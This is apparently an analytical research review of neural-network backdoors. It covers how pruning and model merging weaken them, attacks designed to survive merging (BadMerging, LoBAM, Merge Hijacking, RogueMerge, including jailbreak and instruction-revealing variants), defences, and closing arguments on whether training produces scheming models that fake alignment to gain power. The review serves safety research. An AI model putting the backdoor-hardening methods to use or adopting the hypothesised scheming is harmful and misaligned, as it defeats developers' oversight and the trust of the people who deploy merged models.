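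Older defences prune whole neurons instead of entries of the delta. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. This removes the neurons that carry the backdoor in a simple attack, but an attacker who expects it can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use and leave decoys for the defender to remove. In *SynGhost* (2024), the backdoor in a language model kept working until 35% to 45% of neurons were pruned, depending on the task, and at 50% the model's ordinary performance dropped significantly. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) found that accuracy and attack success in an image model both stayed high over a wide range of pruning and then fell together.

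In one experiment the ordinary skill failed well before the backdoor. *BeniFul* (2024) reports what happened when a random share of the outputs of one block in an image network was dropped:

| Outputs dropped | Accuracy | Attack success, BadNets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 99.6% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% |

The paper takes this as a sign that the network represents triggered pictures sparsely. I think it suggests the opposite, because a signal carried by only a handful of outputs would usually disappear when 95% of them are dropped at random. The backdoor's task is also easier, since it only requires pushing every triggered picture towards one class, whereas ordinary recognition requires telling 100 classes apart. These are activations rather than weights, but deleting parts of the delta could show the same difference.

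If the missing curves showed attack success outlasting the ordinary skill, the backdoor might be spread over more entries, or it might have been stronger than it needed to be. Measuring how far the score for the attacker's class exceeds the others, as well as how often the model picks that class, would help distinguish these explanations. If the curves showed the backdoor failing first, repeated random draws would show whether it depended on a few entries.

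### Behaviours implanted at rank 1

Rank gives a much smaller upper limit than the number of entries does. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. These models have no trigger, so they are not backdoored, but training did implant the behaviour.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to make a model give harmful answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and also saw a sharp rise in harmful answers. A rank-1 adapter for one matrix in a model of this size has fewer than 20,000 trained numbers (one column and one row), which take up about 40 kilobytes.

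A low-rank change can still be large by the other measures. It can alter all the entries of the matrix, of which there may be 70 million. The adapter in this experiment also had a large scaling factor, which increases the norm of the change.

Rao and colleagues question how robust the behaviour is. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove it, and further training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team matched their lengths, retraining brought the behaviour back. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) accepts that emergent misalignment appears even with single rank-1 adapters, but notes that its measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same answers.

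A higher rank gives training more freedom, so one might expect it to implant a behaviour more strongly. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found the opposite when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on computer code with hidden security flaws:

| LoRA rank | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
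| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Full fine-tuning on the same code produced harmful answers about 0.3% of the time. Higher-rank models may have given fewer harmful answers partly because they answered more often in code, but the rate also fell among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64.

Drake and Eberstadt explain this by a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a misbehaving persona and exists before the fine-tuning. In their view, a rank-1 change is too constrained to add writing insecure code as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens the persona, which also produces somewhat insecure code. With a less constrained change, training can teach the narrow task by itself. Consistent with this, rank-1 training moved the activations towards the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away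 from it.

The pattern depends on the model and the data. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave harmful answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32B model on openly harmful medical advice produced harmful answers 22% of the time. So a low-rank change is enough to produce harmful answers in some cases, but it is not necessary.

If the explanation is right, the adapter can be small because it selects a behaviour that the base model already contains. The thirteen numbers that improved a model's mathematics probably worked similarly.

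A backdoor also has to detect its trigger, and a rank-1 change can do this simply. It multiplies the input by its row to get a single number, then adds its column to the output, scaled by that number. If the number is large for inputs with the trigger and close to zero for all others, the change acts only when the trigger is present. This requires the base model to represent the trigger along a direction that is nearly absent from ordinary inputs. A rare word may come close to meeting this requirement, but a writing style shares many features with ordinary text and may need changes in several directions or layers.

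## What merging does to an ordinary backdoor

A merge multiplies each contributor's weight change by a merging coefficient, usually well below 1. Most backdoors not designed to survive merging stop working after this scaling, while the ordinary skills in the same merge mostly survive.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, report the sharpest contrast. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B separately on three tasks: recognising paraphrases, judging whether a sentence answers a question, and detecting hate speech in tweets. They gave the paraphrase model a standard BadNets backdoor, which made it reply with a fixed word whenever a rare string appeared in the input. The attack success rate was 100% before merging, but fell to 0% on all three tasks under all four merging methods they tried. When none of the models had a backdoor, the same merges lowered performance on the three tasks by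 between 1.2 and 5.6 percentage points.

The skills may be less robust than those small losses suggest, because without the base model's scores we can't tell how much of the fine-tuning gain survived. The backdoored model's own skill also declined more than the clean merges would suggest, with paraphrase accuracy falling from 77.2% to between 68.2% and 69.4%. About two thirds of the pairs in this test are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "yes" would score nearly as well. Much of the paraphrase skill may therefore have been lost in that merge along with the backdoor.

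Image models show the same pattern. Before introducing their own BadMerging attack, Zhang and colleagues tested four older attacks on CLIP, merging one backdoored model with five clean models for other tasks. The ranges cover two datasets and, after merging, five merging methods:

| Attack | Success before merging | Success after merging |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0.07–0.12% | 0.02–0.40% |
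| BadNets | 100% | 0.06–4.99% |
| LabelConsistent | 89% | 0–0.68% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 0.30–8.36% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 3.23–28.29% |

The paper's introduction gives the success rate of existing attacks as below 20%, but the highest rate in its results is 28%. TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor survived merging best. Both optimise the trigger, whereas BadNets uses an injected trigger, a fixed pattern that works only because the model was trained to respond to it.

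Merging models trained for the same task weakens a backdoor even more. With one BadNets model among ten, Pawlak and colleagues measured the rates given earlier, 0.20% and 0.26%, which are about the same as for clean models. With one among six, the rates were 0.25% and 0.40% when the other five models had learned the same task, and 2.04% and 0.67% when they had learned different ones. But single-task merges are an uneven comparison between backdoor and skill, because all ten models contribute the skill and only one contributes the backdoor. Averaging therefore keeps whatever the ten deltas have in common at full strength and cuts the backdoor to a tenth.

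### Why the skill survives and the backdoor fails

When models trained on different tasks are merged, each skill also comes from only one model, so its survival needs another explanation. A classifier gives the answer with the highest score, so the useful measure is the margin, which is an answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers.

Suppose that on a triggered input, the attacker's answer starts 6 points behind in the base model, and the backdoored delta adds 10 points at full strength. On an ordinary test question, the right answer starts 1 point behind and the delta adds 5. If these contributions shrink in proportion to the merging coefficient, the margins are:

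trigger margin = −6 + 10 × coefficient

task margin = −1 + 5 × coefficient

| Coefficient | Trigger margin | Task margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 1/3 | −2.7 | +0.7 |
| 0.2 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −5.0 | −0.5 |

Before merging, both behaviours have a margin of 4 and look equally reliable. At a coefficient of 1/3, the backdoor fails and the skill still works. The backdoor fails because it starts further behind, even though the delta adds twice as many points for it as for the skill. The break-even coefficient is the starting deficit divided by the points added, which is 0.6 for the backdoor and 0.2 for the skill.

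The numbers are invented, but measurements on CLIP support the idea that the base model starts much closer to performing the ordinary tasks than to responding to the trigger. According to Zhang and colleagues, the base model classifies 59% of the images in the six tasks correctly, and merging clean models with task arithmetic raises this to 76.5%. A clean fine-tuned model assigns only about one in a thousand images with the BadNets trigger to the attacker's class.

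Interference from the other models could also have disabled the backdoor, so Zhang and colleagues varied the coefficient for the backdoored model alone and kept the clean models in the merge. At a coefficient of 1, the internal representations of triggered images formed a tight cluster, and the merged model gave those images the attacker's label. As the coefficient fell, the representations moved back towards positions matching the images' real content. The backdoor could therefore work alongside the clean models, as long as its own delta was large enough.

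The coefficients at which a backdoor works and fails set limits on its strength. If it works at a coefficient of 1 but fails at 1/3, its delta adds more points than the starting deficit but no more than three times as many. If researchers test it only at 1 and 0.1, and it fails at 0.1, the upper limit is ten times the deficit. These limits apply to points on the model's output and don't show how many weights or directions the backdoor uses.

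### Shrinking a delta and deleting its entries

Merging a delta with a small coefficient changes different measures of its size than randomly deleting entries and rescaling the rest. Multiplying a delta by 1/3 cuts its norm to a third but leaves its rank and number of non-zero entries the same, and describing the result takes only one more number than describing the original. Deletion with rescaling removes most of the entries but preserves the delta's average effect.

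Suppose the 10 points that the backdoor adds in the example behave like a single output. At a drop rate of 0.9, the backdoor would still add 10 points on average. If the effective number of contributing entries is 100, the typical error is 3 points, so the margin of +4 would usually stay positive. Merging at 1/3 adds no such random error, but it reliably reduces the 10 points to 3.3. This backdoor would probably survive losing 90% of its entries, but it would fail in a merge of three models.

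A backdoor can also survive merging but usually not random deletion, because merging tests whether a behaviour is strong enough to survive being scaled down, while deletion tests whether it is spread over many entries. If a single entry added 40 points, a coefficient of 1/3 would leave a margin of +7.3, but random deletion would remove the backdoor in nine draws out of ten.

One of the four merging methods in the Llama-3 experiment was DARE, which randomly deletes entries of the weight change and rescales the rest. The backdoor disappeared in that merge, but it also disappeared under plain task arithmetic, which deletes nothing. Shrinking the weight change is enough to explain both results, so the DARE merge is not evidence that random deletion removes backdoors.

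### Merging as a way to remove backdoors

Merging can serve as a defence, since it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the training data. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged a backdoored BERT model with other models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The backdoor in this table used rare words as its trigger:

| Models averaged with the backdoored one | Coefficient | Attack success |
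|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% |
| One clean model, same dataset | 1/2 | 59.3% |
| One clean model, other reviews | 1/2 | 78.0–99.5% |
| Two clean models, other reviews | 1/3 | 22.3–53.8% |
| Three clean models, other reviews | 1/4 | 13.1% |
| One clean model and four with other backdoors | 1/6 | 12.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91% or higher. A clean model gave the attacker's label to 8.6% of the triggered reviews, so the last two merges removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. The defence also worked without a clean model. Averaging five models with different backdoors reduced this backdoor's success rate to 17.3%.

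The decline is more gradual than in Llama-3, where nothing survived a merge of three models. The BERT backdoor's effect is probably easier to produce, because it only has to switch a review from one label to the other, while the Llama backdoor has to make the model output a word unrelated to the task. Arora and colleagues also tested a language model that produced a fixed malicious text after a trigger, and merging it with one clean model cut the backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%.

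The attack success rate depends on the clean model in the merge as well as the coefficient. At a coefficient of 1/2, the rate ranged from 59.3% to 99.5% across clean models. Clean models for the same kind of task also raise the score of the correct label, and a model trained on the same dataset probably raises it more. This would also explain why Pawlak and colleagues found lower attack success when they merged models for one task.

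The amount of poisoned data made almost no difference. After the six-model merge, the success rate of the rare-word backdoor was between 12.7% and 13.7%, whether the attacker poisoned 1% or 20% of the training examples. The length of training mattered more. When Arora and colleagues trained a backdoored model for nine passes through the data and a clean one for three, the average of the two still had an attack success rate of 67.3%, the highest of the nine combinations they tried. Longer training may have made the backdoor stronger than it needed to be, or the briefly trained clean model may have weakened it less.

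### Broad misalignment

Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods pass on misalignment, such as compliance with harmful requests, as well as skills. Their paper, which Pawlak and colleagues cite, is subtitled "one bad model spoils the bunch". This finding seems to conflict with backdoors that disappear when three models are merged.

Differences in the starting deficit could reconcile the two findings. A backdoor that always gives the same odd response may have about the same deficit on every input, so it fails on nearly all of them at about the same coefficient. With a broad tendency, the deficit varies between inputs. A safety-trained model, for example, may refuse some harmful requests by a wide margin and others only narrowly. Suppose these deficits are spread evenly between 0 and 6 points and a misaligned delta adds 10. At a coefficient of 1/3, the delta adds 3.3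 points, so the merged model would comply with 56% of the requests. At 0.1, it would still comply with 17%. The trigger in the earlier example, with a deficit of 6 on every input, would not work on any input at either coefficient.

The effect of merging also depends on whether the base model has had safety training. If it has not, the refusal of harmful requests is learned in fine-tuning, and merging can weaken it even if none of the merged models is misaligned. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their base models in varying proportions. Scores on a test of toxic output became less safe as the base model's share grew, and levelled off near the base models' own scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed fairly flat. One bad model could therefore make a merge less safe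 partly by reducing the share of safer models in it.

If the base model is already aligned, its safety training enters the merge at full strength. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five task models from aligned bases in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models complied with almost no harmful requests. None of the five had been deliberately misaligned, so this shows only that merging does not necessarily remove safety. Ordinary fine-tuning, however, can erode a model's safety as a side effect. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning* (2024) merged fine-tuned models with the models they came from. This preserved much of the original safety and kept an improvement on the new task, so a broad loss of safety can be diluted too.

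In the most direct comparison, broad tendencies had no advantage over triggered backdoors. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks on merged language models and found a success rate of about 20% for both triggered backdoors and jailbreaking, where the attacker's delta makes the merged model's safety training easier to bypass without a special trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the attack was ineffective.

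Arora and colleagues likewise merged a clean model with one that had learned to mention McDonald's without any trigger. The share of answers mentioning it fell from 3.4% to 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for the clean model. Because the tendency was already weak before merging, this is a less demanding test than a backdoor that works every time.

Having no trigger therefore does not seem to be enough for a behaviour to survive a merge. A small starting deficit should help, and so should having several contributing models with the same tendency, because their contributions add up as they do for a shared skill. The second condition is quite plausible for safety, since fine-tuning may have weakened refusals in both a mathematics model and a programming model from different developers, even though the two are unlikely to share a secret trigger.

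## Backdoors designed to survive merging

An ordinary backdoor fails in a merge when the shrunken delta no longer makes up for the trigger's starting deficit. An attacker can respond by strengthening the delta or reducing the deficit. Most published attacks on merging do at least one of these, and their results show which kinds of size affect whether a backdoor survives.

### Triggers that already work on the base model

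An attacker does not know which merging coefficient the victim will choose, so Zhang and colleagues designed BadMerging to work at both small and large coefficients. When the coefficient is small, the merged model responds to a triggered picture almost as clean models would, so the attack depends largely on the trigger itself. On merged CLIP models, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. It can also target a task that another contributor's model was trained for. For example, if the attacker contributes a model for everyday objects and someone else contributes one for traffic signs, the attack can make the merged model label a speed-limit sign with the trigger as a stop sign.

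Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers an attacker optimises against the base model, which they call inherent triggers, can work without any backdoored model. These triggers worked on the unmodified base model and on a merge of only clean models. The injected trigger of BadNets had no effect until a backdoored model joined the merge.

Part of the effect that survives merging in a BadMerging attack therefore comes from the trigger, not the attacker's delta. In the earlier example with invented margins, cutting the trigger's deficit from 6 points to 1 would lower the break-even coefficient from 0.6 to 0.1. A 99% success rate alone does not show how much of the effect comes from the trigger and how much from the weights. To isolate the delta's contribution, researchers would have to compare the trigger's margins on the backdoored merge with its margins on a merge of clean models.

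The other models in the merge matter too. Pawlak and colleagues merged one BadMerging model with five clean ones, at a coefficient of 0.2 in every case. These are the attack success rates:

| Task of the five clean models | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's | 34.94% | 96.95% |
| Five different tasks | 99.92% | 99.89% |

On CIFAR-100, attack success rises from 35% to almost 100%, even though the attacker contributes the same kind of delta at the same strength. This fits the earlier explanation that clean models for the same task raise the score of the correct label. In merges without a backdoored model, the inherent trigger also weakened as the merge included more models for its own task, but not when the models had different tasks.

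### Enlarging a small delta

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoBAM*, tested whether BadMerging still works when the attacker can only afford LoRA. They merged one malicious CLIP model with five clean ones:

| Attacker's fine-tuning | Norm of the delta | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 129.37 | 98.56% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 7.99 | 58.62% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5.30 | 57.33% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 4.22 | 46.78% |

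They attribute the drop to the smaller norm. LoRA makes the norm 16 to 31 times smaller, yet about half of the attack success remains, and the inherent trigger probably accounts for some of that. But LoRA also limits the rank of the weight change, so we can't tell from the table whether the smaller norm or the limited rank caused the drop.

The LoBAM attack enlarges the difference between a malicious and a clean LoRA model without changing that difference's rank. With rank-8 models, the attack's success rate rose to between 96% and 100% across three sets of tasks and three simple merging methods. Under AdaMerging, which learns separate coefficients for each layer, it rose from between 10% and 36% to between 74% and 86%. The attacker's final weight change has a rank of at most 16 in each matrix, so low rank was not the main obstacle to the backdoor surviving merging.

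The backdoor's success levelled off once its enlarged delta reached a norm of roughly 30 to 40, while the clean models' deltas had a norm of about 62. By this measure, a backdoor that survives merging can require a smaller weight change than an ordinary skill.

However, the difference that LoBAM enlarges, between the malicious and clean LoRA deltas, contains more than a backdoor. Yin and colleagues report the norm of the attacker's delta at five scaling factors. The squared norm of one vector plus k times another is quadratic in k, so three of these norms determine the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them, and the other two fit closely. The clean delta has a norm of about 12, the malicious delta about 5, and their difference about 11. The difference has a cosine similarity of about −0.9 with the clean delta, so it points mostly in the opposite direction.

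The supposedly malicious part is therefore mostly the clean delta in reverse. Enlarging it strengthens the backdoor but also subtracts the ordinary skill several times over. This should reduce clean accuracy. It could also make the attack look stronger than the backdoor alone would, because a trigger can more easily change a model's prediction when the model recognises the picture less well. LoBAM's tables don't include clean accuracy, so they don't show whether this happens.

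Yuan and colleagues tested LoBAM on Llama-3-8B and measured how enlarging the weight change affected clean performance. With a moderate enlargement, the attack succeeded only 0.4% of the time after merging with task arithmetic. A stronger one raised the success rate to 100%, but clean performance fell from 77.8% to 50.6% on paraphrases, from 84.6% to 71.8% on judging answers, and from 85.8% to 60.8% on hate speech. The attacker's model scored zero on its advertised task before merging, so anyone who tested it would have rejected it.

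### Attacks on language models

Yuan and colleagues designed Merge Hijacking to avoid this problem. The method learns the backdoor from several tasks at once so that it does not depend on any one of them. It then makes the resulting backdoor vector sparser, scales it up, and trains the model on the advertised task to restore its normal performance.

On Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 92% to 100% of the time across three tasks and four merging methods. Clean performance was at most 3.4 points below that of a merge of clean models. The success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged models rose from two to six, and remained high when the attacker's model had a coefficient of 0.2. In a merge with two publicly available mathematics models, the success rate was 81% on paraphrases and 77% on school mathematics problems.

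Merge Hijacking did far worse in a later test. In their work on RogueMerge, Zhang and colleagues merged four Llama-3-8B models, one each for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. The backdoor was meant to make the model output a particular web address. Merge Hijacking succeeded 100% of the time before merging, but 0% of the time after merging with any of the four methods in the main comparison.

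They attribute the failure to how language models write. Each word depends on the previous ones, so a small early error can derail the rest of the output. Yuan and colleagues' own measurements support this, since their attack became less successful as the attacker's chosen output grew longer. The clean models may also matter. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 500 examples, compared with 20,000 in the later test, so the deltas competing with their backdoor were probably weaker.

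RogueMerge trains the attacker's delta to work across simulated merges rather than in a single fixed model. The simulations vary the coefficient and add the most damaging kind of interference. In the same comparison, its backdoor succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, including on tasks contributed by other models. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the base, it succeeded 73% of the time on the attacker's task and 89% on other tasks.

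The method also works for behaviours without a trigger. On jailbreaking prompts like those used in training, the merged model complied 77% of the time on average, compared with 2% for a merge of clean models. But dilution still weakened the behaviour in a test that varied the number of models, where jailbreaking success fell from 88% to 64% once the merge included five tasks.

### Norm, direction and number of entries

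The clearest evidence on norm comes from a defence that Zhang and colleagues tested against RogueMerge. It caps the norm of the deltas before merging, and the tight cap allows a third of the norm that the loose one does. The last column gives the average performance of the merges with a backdoor, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Cap on the norm | Backdoor | Jailbreaking | Revealing hidden instructions | Performance |
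|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 69.8% | 78.0% | 132% |
| Loose | 80.0% | 46.5% | 67.7% | 130% |
| Medium | 40.5% | 40.3% | 68.3% | 123% |
| Tight | 0% | 29.5% | 66.0% | 112% |

The backdoor disappears as the norm shrinks, just as ordinary backdoors do at small merging coefficients. The tendency to reveal hidden instructions hardly changes, perhaps because repeating text already in the input requires only a small change to the model. Different behaviours in the same model can therefore need weight changes with very different norms.

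With the medium cap, the backdoor fails more often than it succeeds, and performance stays at 123%, the same as an uncapped merge of clean models. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of performance from capping prohibitive, which is fair for the tight cap but not for the medium one.

Merge Hijacking also depends on scale, though less consistently. On the paraphrase task, the attack's success rate was zero without enlargement and rose to 56%, 99.6% and 100% as Yuan and colleagues enlarged the backdoor vector. On the other two tasks it was 100% even without enlargement, a difference the paper does not explain. Too much enlargement was again harmful, leaving clean performance 9 to 15 points below that of a clean merge at the highest setting.

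An ordinary injected trigger can also survive merging if its vector is strong enough. In merges of six models, Pawlak and colleagues' sign-agreement vectors raised the success rate of BadNets to 100% and lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. These vectors are probably longer than a single backdoor vector. They were much less effective in the merges of ten models, where the coefficient was only 0.1.

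The number of entries seems to matter much less. Merge Hijacking's attack succeeded 100% of the time whether its backdoor vector kept 30% or 80% of its entries. It also succeeded about 94% of the time when the victim merged with DARE, but that was a mild test. The drop rate was only 0.2, so even a backdoor that depended on a single entry would survive 80% of the time.

One result appears to contradict this. Merge Hijacking succeeded only about 33% of the time without the step that thins out the backdoor vector. Yuan and colleagues think the step removes noise, but it also rescales the remaining entries, which changes the norm as well as the number of entries. The norm should increase only slightly when 80% of the entries remain, so this does not easily explain a jump from 33% to 100% either. Comparing thinned and unthinned vectors of equal norm would help separate the two effects.

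Deleting entries did weaken one of the RogueMerge attacks. The merging method DELLA, which is more likely to delete small entries than large ones, cut jailbreaking success on familiar prompts to 54%, compared with 76% to 92% under the other three methods. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 100%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DELLA discards entries the jailbreaking attack relies on, so the two behaviours may differ in how much they depend on small entries.

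Two deltas with the same norm can affect the trigger very differently, depending on their direction. The attack that reveals hidden instructions succeeded less than 30% of the time when Zhang and colleagues simulated interference with random noise, but 78% of the time when they simulated it in the most damaging direction. Random changes in a space of billions of dimensions rarely hit the few directions that matter, so simulating them prepares the delta poorly for a real merge.

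Zhang and colleagues also found that the attackers' deltas were almost orthogonal to the clean ones, with average cosine similarities of −0.01 for the backdoor and 0.006 for jailbreaking, so clean deltas do little to cancel the attack overall. Near-orthogonality cannot fully explain why the attack survives, because the deltas for ordinary skills are also nearly orthogonal to each other, and a similarity averaged over all the weights can hide strong interference in a few directions.

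Yin and colleagues offer another test of direction, but it is unconvincing because they enlarged the base weights along with the delta, which would disrupt almost any model. When they multiplied the malicious model's weights by increasing amounts, attack success soon fell below 1%. They conclude that enlarging everything fails because it does not target the malicious part. Enlarging the whole delta but not the base weights would have been a fairer comparison.

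Neither norm nor direction reliably identifies an attacker's delta. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the malicious delta's average cosine distance from the others was 0.9634, within the clean deltas' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which a behaviour can be absent from each contributing model and appear only after merging.

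### Defences as evidence of shared structure

Pawlak and colleagues tested their defence, which subtracts a known backdoor's vector to weaken an unknown backdoor, on merges of ten models, one of which carried a BadMerging backdoor. They made their own backdoor vectors with a white square or a BadNets pattern as the trigger, and subtracted one of them during the merge. The numbers are attack success rates in per cent:

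| Subtracted vector | Single attack vector, CIFAR-100 | Single attack vector, ImageNet100 | Sign-agreement vector, CIFAR-100 | Sign-agreement vector, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.29 | 84.01 | 97.21 | 99.99 |
| White square | 20.65 | 66.83 | 94.69 | 99.83 |
| BadNets pattern | 16.56 | 65.26 | 89.21 | 99.89 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than half a point. A stronger subtraction reduced the single vector's success on ImageNet100 to 50.7% and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

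Surprisingly, a vector made with a plain white square weakens an attack with an optimised trigger, so the two backdoors probably have something in common. They may share the hidden behaviour itself, or subtracting the square's vector may make the model less sensitive to small, conspicuous patches in general, which would also weaken the part of the attack that comes from the base model. A useful control would be to subtract the difference between two clean models, scaled to the same norm. If that did not weaken the attack, training noise could not explain the result.

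The sign-agreement vector's resistance to subtraction on ImageNet100 is weak evidence against shared structure. An attack that succeeds 99.99% of the time may be much stronger than it needs to be, so the subtraction could remove a good part of its effect without weakening it enough to make it fail. On CIFAR-100, where the attack has a smaller margin, subtracting the BadNets vector cut success by 8 points.

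Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, look for the harmful delta entries. They disturb the model's inputs and find the entries that are most sensitive to the disturbance. They assume that backdoors rely on these entries, so they reset them to their base values. A second mask reduces interference between the tasks.

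One defence was tested by merging six CLIP models, some of which carried a backdoor. Compared with the strongest ordinary merging method, it reduced the average attack success rate from 37.7% to 35.8% with two backdoored models and from 44.8% to 36.1% with four. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points in both cases. Adding a BadMerging attack raised the success rates by only 0.6 and 1.1 points, but without the result for an unprotected merge, it is hard to tell how much the defence limited the increase.

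These averages look high partly because the trigger also misleads clean models. On single clean models for the six tasks, it succeeded 24.8% of the time on average, and between 2.4% and 42.1% on individual tasks. A comparison with those rates gives a clearer picture of the two backdoored tasks in the first merge:

| Task | Clean single model | Ordinary merge | Merge with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
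| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 42.1% | 46.0% | 43.4% |
| Satellite land use (EuroSAT) | 24.4% | 95.7% | 85.6% |

The defence leaves almost nothing of the first backdoor's effect, but the ordinary merge had already removed most of it. The second backdoor survives both the ordinary merge and the defence. If all backdoors used the same sensitive entries, the defence would probably work about equally well on the two tasks, so they seem to share only limited structure. The second backdoor may also have been much stronger.

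Yang and colleagues argue that backdoors spread to clean tasks through weights that several tasks share. In their example, the trigger misled a clean model for reading house numbers (SVHN) 36.2% of the time before merging. The rate rose to 73.2% after the model was merged by plain averaging with five others, two of them backdoored.

Much of this rise probably happened because averaging made the model worse at reading house numbers. Its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.0%, and a model that reads digits badly is easier to mislead. RegMean, a merging method that kept accuracy at 92.9%, had a trigger rate of only 42.7%.

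Increasing the number of backdoored models from two to four gives better evidence of spreading. The trigger rate on house numbers rose by 16 points under plain averaging and 27 points under RegMean, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. One of the two added backdoored models reads handwritten digits, a closely related task. On texture recognition, which has little in common with any of the backdoored tasks, the trigger rate fell by about 4 points under both methods. Backdoors may therefore share weights mainly when their tasks also share weights.

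## From weight counts to arguments about hidden goals

Some researchers also worry about hidden behaviour that, unlike a backdoor, nobody implants on purpose. A model might acquire a goal of its own, behave well in training because this helps it keep the goal and gain influence, and act on the goal later. Joe Carlsmith calls this scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023), and Evan Hubinger calls it deceptive alignment in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022).

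A schemer has to understand that it is in training, have a goal that extends beyond the current episode (the stretch of activity that training scores), and conclude that scoring well now will give it power later. In training, it could behave exactly like a model that has the goals its developers intended. The debate is therefore about whether training tends to produce schemers or models with the intended goals when both would score equally well, and much of it concerns how many weights and how much computation a hidden goal requires.

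### The simplicity and speed arguments

Hubinger imagines a model as having three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any capable model needs much the same knowledge and procedure, so he compares only the goals. An aligned model's weights have to specify what its developers want, which may be complicated. A schemer's weights can specify any simple long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because the schemer can use its knowledge of the world to work out what its developers want. The schemer's algorithm therefore has a shorter description, and Hubinger expects training to favour short descriptions.

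But the schemer has to reason from its goal of gold coins to good behaviour every time, while the aligned model can act directly. In Hubinger's terms, the schemer uses more compute but need not be more complex. He doubts that a preference for speed will prevent scheming, because developers keep building larger models that can compute more. He also cites a translation experiment in which the smallest networks able to fit the training data did worst on new data.

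Hubinger's second argument is about the path that training takes. Suppose a model wants gold coins within the current episode, which is only roughly what its developers want. Training could correct this goal through many small improvements, or it could extend the goal to gold coins at any time. A model with the extended goal that understood its training would have a reason to behave perfectly. Hubinger considers this extension a short and simple change. Carlsmith is less sure, because training moves in small steps that each have to raise the score, and slightly extending the time horizon may not raise it.

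Carlsmith also gives rough estimates of the sizes involved, for a model with a trillion weights:

| Quantity | Assumptions | Share of the model's resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weights saved if a schemer need not represent a concept like honesty | 10,000 such concepts take up 1% of the weights | 1 in 1 million |
| Weights saved if every model has the concept and the goal only points to it | 2⁵⁰ concepts, one weight per bit | 1 in 20 billion |
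| Computation lost to deciding to scheme | 10 of 10,000 successive steps | 1 in 1,000 |

The second row is more realistic than the first, because a schemer also has to understand honesty in order to fake it. Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation scheming requires probably outweighs the weights it saves, though both effects may be too small to affect training. The computation estimate assumes that the model finishes deciding to scheme before it starts its task. A model that did both in parallel, or remembered its decision, would be at less of a disadvantage.

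Whether saving 50 weights is negligible depends on how training favours simplicity. If simplicity matters because it frees weights for other uses, saving 50 out of a trillion makes no difference. But if a model's probability halved with every extra bit in its description, saving 50 bits would multiply the schemer's odds by 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. Hubinger comes closer to assuming it when he says that a bias towards schemers worth 10 bits might be easy to overcome, while one worth 10,000 bits could require fundamentally different training. Under the halving rule, a 10-bit bias means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

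### Replies up to 2026

The best-known reply is Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly attack the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because so many different goals would lead to scheming. They point out that the same reasoning implies neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else. In one experiment, a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition generalised to other sums, even though nearly all the functions that fit those examples get most other sums wrong.

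They also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "likely to result from training", the simplicity argument is circular. They further argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Backdoors show that networks can learn such sharp changes when the training examples reward them. No training example would reward a schemer's change in behaviour, so backdoors do not refute the objection.

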